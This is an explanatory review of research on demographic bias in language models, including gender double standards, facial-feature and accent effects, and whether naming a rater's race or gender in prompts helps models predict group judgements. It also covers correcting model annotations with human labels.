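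Using a model as the judge adds another uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored the replies, blamed men 22 points more than women in its own replies, and many of the replies it scored revealed the user's gender. If it also rates the same sentence as harsher when addressed to a man, it inflates every model's gap. Researchers could check this by swapping the gendered words in a finished reply and having Gemini score it again. Bias in the judge wouldn't easily explain why the gap ranges from 7.5 points for Kimi to 37.4 for Doubao, so the models themselves probably differ.

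One could argue that a man should get a stronger warning than a woman in the scenarios involving mild violence or physical coercion, because men are on average more likely to injure women than the reverse. This argument justifies more concern about safety, but not more blame for the same act, and it doesn't apply to the scenario about money for bees. GAMA-Bench has no human reference ratings for these replies, so it measures the models' double standard but doesn't show whether people have a larger or smaller one.

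Earlier models also tended to favour women. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) gave models pairs of stories that differed in the character's gender. When the moral verdict changed within a pair, the woman got the more favourable one in 85 percent of cases for GPT-4 Turbo and in more than 80 percent for every open model tested.

That 85 percent covers only the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's verdict flipped, and it had the fewest flips of any model tested. Suppose it flipped on 20 of 1,000 pairs and favoured the woman in 17 of them. McNemar's test gives (17 − 3)² / 20 = 9.8, so the direction is unlikely to be chance. But across all 1,000 pairs, the flips favour the woman only 1.4 percentage points more often than the man, so their direction means little to a user without the flip rate.

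### Clothes, age and body type

Some features of a photograph affect models' judgements more than the person's gender or race. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 realistic faces and about 50 edited versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as glasses, a tattoo or clothing. Six open models chose between opposite descriptions of each person, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" or "wealthy" and "poor", on 25 traits. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated every question 12 times, then calculated the share of favourable answers.

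They measured an edit's effect by the average signed shift, which is the edited face's share of favourable answers minus the original face's, averaged. They tested this shift with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one average per face, so that hundreds of answers about the same face didn't count as independent evidence. Clothing had the largest effects. Worn or damaged clothes lowered ratings more than flattering cues raised them, while hair colour and skin irregularities made almost no difference. Around 15 features accounted for nearly 80 percent of the total shift.

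Clothing is also the least controlled edit. The original images show only the head and shoulders, but the clothing images show the whole body, so part of the shift may come from the wider view.

Kolli and colleagues didn't include gender or ethnicity in the edits. Instead, they compared different generated faces, using the standard deviation of the groups' average scores. The standard deviation was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. With two groups, it is half the difference between them, so male and female faces differed by about 6 percentage points on a typical trait. Elderly and obese people got less favourable answers on both warmth and competence. The standard deviation measures only the size of a difference, so the figures for gender and ethnicity don't show which groups were judged less favourably.

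Lum and colleagues showed that chance inflates such figures. If scores for individual faces had a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone would produce a figure of about 0.017 for the five ethnic groups and 0.007 for the two genders.

The clothing result suggests that tests on ordinary photographs can mislead. If the women in a dataset wear smarter clothes than the men, a model may rate them as wealthier without responding to their gender. An evaluator who compared the two groups would find a gender gap and would need edited images to trace it to the clothes.

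### Accents

Comparing voices raises the same problem, because speakers with different accents also differ in pitch, pace and recording quality. *VIBE* (2026) tested speech-input models with real recordings and measured how much their answers varied with the speaker's accent, with higher scores meaning more variation. On L2-ARCTIC, a collection of recordings from 24 speakers, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. These scores don't show whether any particular accent fared worse.

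With 24 speakers, each first language has only a few voices, so one unusual voice could look like an effect of accent. The best evidence against this comes from a second collection, in which different speakers all read the same paragraph. Advice again had the highest score and job candidates the lowest. Models that varied most with accent in one collection also tended to do so in the other (rank correlation 0.76). The differences between models and between tasks therefore seem fairly stable.

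The low score for job candidates is mildly reassuring, since people might worry about accents most in hiring. But a small average difference can still decide who gets an interview when many candidates are closely matched.

In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces, so any change in a model's rating of the speaker's language skills can't be due to the audio. The effect of the face differed between English and Korean, so a test in one language may not predict how a model treats speakers of another.

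## What happens when the prompt names a rater's race or gender

If a model's ratings are further from Black raters' than from White raters', a simple remedy to try is asking it for Black raters' view. This is an example of demographic prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person of a stated gender, race or other group. Sun and colleagues asked how offensive "a White person" would think a text is. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* told the model that it was a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. Amin and colleagues asked for the percentage of a group that would find a comment toxic. If any of these prompts worked reliably, researchers could use them to estimate the views of groups that they struggle to recruit.

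### Measuring the effect of a prompt

To test a prompt, researchers compare the model's answers with the named group's ratings twice, once with the group in the prompt and once without. Occhipinti and colleagues use their similarity score s, which is 1 when the model's distribution of ratings matches the group's exactly:

Δs = s(with the group named) − s(without it)

A positive Δs means that naming the group brought the model's ratings closer to the group's. Both comparisons use the same human ratings, so most of the false gap caused by having few raters in a group cancels out.

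Without a profile in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's similarity on the Reddit comment about religious politicians was 0.76 to the four male raters and 0.64 to the four female raters. Its similarity to the men rose to 0.91 (Δs = 0.15) when the prompt said the rater was a man, but its similarity to the women rose only to 0.67 when the prompt said the rater was a woman.

Even that small gain is doubtful. Adding the woman profile lowered the model's average rating from 3.5 to 1.2, below the women's average of 2.5. With the profile, the model put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all", although one of the four women had rated the comment 5.

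### Mixed results from nine models

Sun and colleagues measured the change in absolute error when they added a rater's gender or race to the prompt. Naming the group reduced GPT-3.5's and FLAN-UL2's errors in predicting how offensive Asian raters found comments. It also helped GPT-3.5 predict Black raters' offensiveness ratings, but made no difference to GPT-4. On politeness, identifying the rater as Black increased both GPT models' errors.

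Refusals complicate these results. GPT-3.5 and the Tulu2 models often declined to give a rating, especially for offensiveness and when the prompt mentioned Black people. If a model given a rater profile refuses mostly on the worst comments, the comments it does rate are easier than the ones it rates without a profile.

Newer models are no more consistent. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tested profiles that gave a rater's gender, age and education, but not race, and measured how far each model's estimate of a group's view was from the group's actual view. On politeness, the profiles cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error from 12 percentage points to 7. On offensiveness, they raised Claude Haiku 4.5's error from 29 points to 48 and left GPT-5.2's at about 18. Showing Claude Haiku 4.5 ten example ratings instead of a profile reduced its error to 5 points.

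### House numbers and zodiac signs

A model's answer may change simply because the prompt is longer or describes a person. To check for this, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* also gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet placebo profiles, made of details that shouldn't affect a rating: a height, a zodiac sign, a house number, a favourite colour and something the person enjoys, such as sleep. The table shows the average absolute change from the rating without a profile, in points on the five-point scale.

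| Model and task | Demographic profile | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Claude, offensiveness | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, politeness | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Claude, politeness | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In three of the four comparisons, the placebo changed ratings at least as much as the demographic profile. The study still concludes that demographic profiles have a more systematic effect, because the changes varied with the attribute named. It cites GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings, which changed by 0.29 points for non-binary profiles and 0.18 for men. But they also changed by 0.29 for people born under Cancer and 0.21 for Geminis, so irrelevant details can produce a difference of this size.

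The evidence is stronger for age. Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points when the profile described someone aged 18 to 24, and the change grew fairly steadily with age, reaching 0.26 for people over 65. No placebo detail changed the ratings by more than 0.21.

These figures don't show whether the ratings improved. Suppose a model gives an email a 2 and older raters average 3. A profile that raises the answer to 3 and one that lowers it to 1 both produce an absolute change of 1. Random changes also add up instead of cancelling out. If a zodiac sign raises 12 ratings in 100 by a point and lowers 12 others by a point, the average absolute change is 0.24, even though the average rating doesn't change. The study took its demographic profiles from real POPQUORN raters, so it could have compared each prompted answer with that person's own rating, but it reports only the size of the change.

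### Which groups gain and which lose

Occhipinti and colleagues did measure direction, by prompting 23 open models with profiles of one or two attributes and comparing the answers with the matching group's ratings of politeness, offensiveness and intimacy.

Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero. On offensiveness the average effect was −0.011, mostly because Ministral 14B lost 0.080. The other 11 averaged about −0.005.

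The averages combine opposite effects on different groups. Compared with using no profile, adding one brought instruction-tuned models slightly closer to White raters and men, but took them further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Telling models to answer as a Black person reduced their match with Black raters by 0.033 across the three tasks, the largest loss for a single attribute.

Most of the harm was in offensiveness ratings, where the change was −0.074 for Black raters and −0.035 for women. For Black women it was −0.087 (95 percent confidence interval −0.132 to −0.051), a loss of about 0.35 points on the five-point scale. Results for politeness did not worsen for any minority group.

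Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt written as an interview, in which the rater states their own race or gender. The average effect on instruction-tuned models was then negative for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. The benefit to White raters and men with the original prompt therefore depends on its wording. The harm to Black raters appeared with both prompts and was slightly larger with the interview.

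### Real differences and the prompt's version of them

A profile could fail because the model incorrectly predicts how a group's ratings differ. To check this, Occhipinti and colleagues compared each group's actual distance from the average of all raters with the change its profile produced, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

Black raters' offensiveness ratings were 0.052 above the average, but including a Black rater profile in the prompt raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 50 percent more than the actual difference. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but the woman profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger a stereotype that these groups are easily offended.

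The Black profile moved ratings in the right direction, but agreement fell, probably because the models were already rating most comments at least as offensive as Black raters did. Raising every rating by 0.080 on this scale can lower s by at most 0.080, and the actual drop was 0.074, so nearly all of the movement seems to have been away from Black raters' ratings.

Comparing each profile with the overall average also mixes the effect of the named group with a shared effect, since a profile can raise or lower every rating regardless of the group it names. The table removes the shared effect by subtracting one profile's published effect from another's.

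| Comparison | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness: women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Intimacy: Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy: women minus men | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Politeness: Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness: Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |

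The stereotype explanation fits offensiveness well, because instruction-tuned models exaggerate the racial difference and produce a difference between women and men that human raters don't show. It fits the other tasks less well. The models reproduce the difference between Black and White raters almost exactly on intimacy and reverse it on politeness.

The Asian profile looks better in this comparison than in the original one. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that the profile raised politeness ratings although Asian raters' scores are below average. But the White profile raised them more, and the difference between the two profiles is close to the real difference between Asian and White raters. These are averages over many texts, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that a model can predict which emails the groups disagree about.

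### Why politeness ratings seem to improve

On the 0-to-1 scale, the models' politeness ratings averaged 0.38 without a profile, compared with 0.58 for people. Almost anything that raises the models' ratings will therefore bring them closer to every group's. If a profile raises the models' average to 0.43, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15, whether the profile gives the rater's race or only their star sign.

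The results fit this explanation. Across models and profiles, larger increases in politeness ratings went with larger gains in agreement (a correlation of 0.75). But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. The White profile raised instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.051, although White raters' own ratings are almost exactly average.

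On offensiveness the correlation was −0.93, so the more a profile raised the ratings, the more agreement fell. In both tasks the result depended mainly on whether the general shift in ratings reduced or increased an existing offset. Occhipinti and colleagues could have tested this directly with placebo profiles, such as one naming a favourite colour, but didn't use them. If a favourite colour improved agreement on politeness as much as a race did, the improvement would have nothing to do with race.

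### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Profiles worked better on base models, helping 10 of the 11 and, on average, bringing the models closer to every group. The average gain was only 0.014, but mode accuracy also improved, so the gain wasn't just a result of spread-out probabilities.

Each of these 11 models also has an instruction-tuned version with the same architecture and initial training, so the difference must come from the later training or from how the researchers used the two versions. Occhipinti and colleagues reasonably describe instruction tuning as a possible source of the unequal effects, but the comparison can't show which part of the training is responsible. Companies tune models on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and safety rules, and any of these could teach a model to expect certain groups to take offence.

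The base and instruction-tuned models also started with different offsets in their ratings. Base models overrated offensiveness, and most profiles reduced this error by lowering their ratings. Profiles for Black raters, Asian raters and women raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect the starting offsets and whether the profiles raised or lowered ratings, more than any difference in what the models have learned about groups. The prompt format also differed, because instruction-tuned models received the question as a chat and base models received it as plain text.

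Base models are still not the better choice. Without profiles, they scored 0.077 lower than instruction-tuned models, and the gain of 0.014 makes up less than a fifth of that difference. Choosing a larger model doesn't help either, since the effect of a profile was unrelated to the number of parameters.

### Using human labels to correct the model

Researchers can ask some members of a group for their views and use the answers to correct a model, instead of asking the model to imitate the group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* develops a method for this called perspective-driven inference. The method estimates a group's average view of a collection of texts, such as the share of comments that people over 50 find offensive, but it doesn't produce a better label for any single comment.

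In the main tests, each dataset had 1,000 human labels, and the method could see only 200 of them. It works as follows:

1. The model labels every text.
2. The researchers reveal 100 human labels chosen at random and compare them with the model's.
3. A second, much simpler model learns to predict the size of the error from the rater's gender, race, age and education.
4. The researchers reveal the other 100 labels in three batches, choosing more from raters for whom the predicted error is large and updating the predictions after each batch.
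5. They use the differences between the human and model labels to correct the estimate for each group.

The correction in the last step is

estimate = λ × M(unlabelled) + [H(labelled) − λ × M(labelled)]

M is the share of texts that the model calls offensive, H is the share that human raters call offensive, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. Suppose λ is 1 and the model flags 60 percent of the texts without human labels. On the texts with human labels, it flags 58 percent and the raters flag 35 percent. The model is 23 points too high there, so the estimate is 60 − 23 = 37 percent. If the model is useless, λ can be set to 0, and the estimate then uses only the human labels.

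Because the method picks some labels more often than others, each label also needs a weight. A label with a 50 percent chance of selection counts twice, and one with a 10 percent chance counts ten times. Without these weights, the raters the model predicts worst would dominate the estimate.

The table shows the average error of each method with GPT-5.2, in percentage points.

| Method | Politeness: all ages | Politeness: 50 and over | Offensiveness: all ages | Offensiveness: 50 and over |
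|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7.5 | 11.5 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Model with demographic profile | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Corrected, labels chosen at random | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected, labels chosen by predicted error | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

On offensiveness, correction with human labels greatly reduced the error, but demographic profiles made almost no difference. Nearly all of the improvement came from having any human labels. For people over 50, 200 random labels cut the error from 27.9 points to 5.6, and targeting the labels reduced it only to 5.2. Targeting also raised the average error across age groups. The error for people under 35 rose from 2.4 points to 7.3, although they supplied almost as many labels as before (85 instead of 87), so the unequal weights probably caused the increase.

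The published tables omit the simplest alternative, which is to average the human labels and ignore the model. Random selection gave about 22 labels from people over 50. If a third of their labels are "offensive", the average of those 22 would typically be off by about 7 points. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have added a little information after its output was corrected using human labels.

Targeting doesn't necessarily help the groups that most concern auditors. On offensiveness, it chose fewer labels from Black raters than random selection (an average of 6.8 instead of 9.0). On the sarcasm data, where gpt-oss-120b's error rate was highest for Black raters, targeting chose more of their labels (31.7 instead of 22.9). The error in estimating their view was 8.2 points, compared with 8.7 for random selection and 8.6 for the model alone with no examples or human labels. These differences are too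 small to matter much. For Asian raters, targeting raised the error from 8.8 points to 12.4.

The method works only if the model's errors differ between groups. In simulations, targeting helped most when the group made up less than 10 percent of the data and the model's error rate for it was at least 20 points higher. If the errors are similar, the simpler model learns only noise. The study recommends using the first batch of random labels to check for a difference before deciding whether to target the rest.

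### When a model is better than a few people

Human labels are noisy too, which is the basis of an argument in favour of using models. Amin and colleagues treat the share of a group that would find a comment toxic as an unknown number, and ask who estimates it best. When k estimates are averaged, the expected squared error is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

μ is the bias, the amount by which the estimates are too high or too low on average. V is the variance of a single estimate around that average, and γ is the correlation between different estimates' errors. More estimates shrink only the last term. If everyone makes the same mistake, asking ten times as many people won't remove it.

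For yes-or-no labels (1 or 0) from randomly chosen members of the group, μ and γ are zero, but V is large. If 60 percent of women find a comment toxic, one woman's label has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 as an estimate of that proportion. Averaging four women's labels reduces the error to 0.06. A model that estimates the percentage has some bias, but its answers hardly vary, so its error can be lower than that of one woman's label even if it has less information about women's views than she does.

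In the tests, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels, but its error was still large. A squared error of 0.06 corresponds to a typical miss of 24 percentage points, so the model could estimate 36 or 84 percent when the real figure is 60. Asking the model repeatedly barely improves the estimate because its answers are nearly identical, and averaging estimates from different companies' models reduced the error only modestly.

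Models compared better with people when both had to guess what percentage of a group would object. The GPT models had lower errors than individual people when predicting the views of women, men and non-binary people, even when those individuals belonged to the group in question. People usually guessed too low, and they were least accurate when predicting another group's views, particularly when women predicted men's.

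Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting bias into two errors, a wrong picture of who belongs to the group and a mistake in turning that picture into a number. If each lowers the estimate by 0.1, the squared bias is 0.04, twice the sum of their separate contributions. If one lowers the estimate by 0.1 and the other raises it by 0.1, they cancel. Amin and colleagues suggest that in people the two errors tend to push the estimate in the same direction, because people imagine that the group's members resemble their own friends and also assume that others share their reactions. Their experiments didn't measure the two errors separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

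Extra reasoning doesn't reliably make a model's estimates more accurate. In Qwen 3 models, it lowered estimates of non-binary people's views. This made the 8-billion-parameter version more accurate, because its average estimate had been 79 percent against a real figure of 63 percent. The 32-billion-parameter version had started at 61 percent, so it became less accurate. As with the politeness profiles, whether a general shift improved accuracy depended on the starting point.

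The case for using models as raters is strongest when the group is large and varied, when only a few labels are affordable, or when the available raters come from outside the group. It is weaker for small or narrowly defined groups. On the DICES chatbot conversations, the errors of all 16 models tested grew as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models were more accurate for young men with little education than for young people in general.

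Noise in the human ratings probably explains some of the growth in error. DICES-350 has only 22 Latino raters, so very few of them are college-educated women. The models generally make larger errors when estimating Black people's views than White people's. Noise is a less likely explanation for that gap, because the dataset has almost the same number of Black and White raters.
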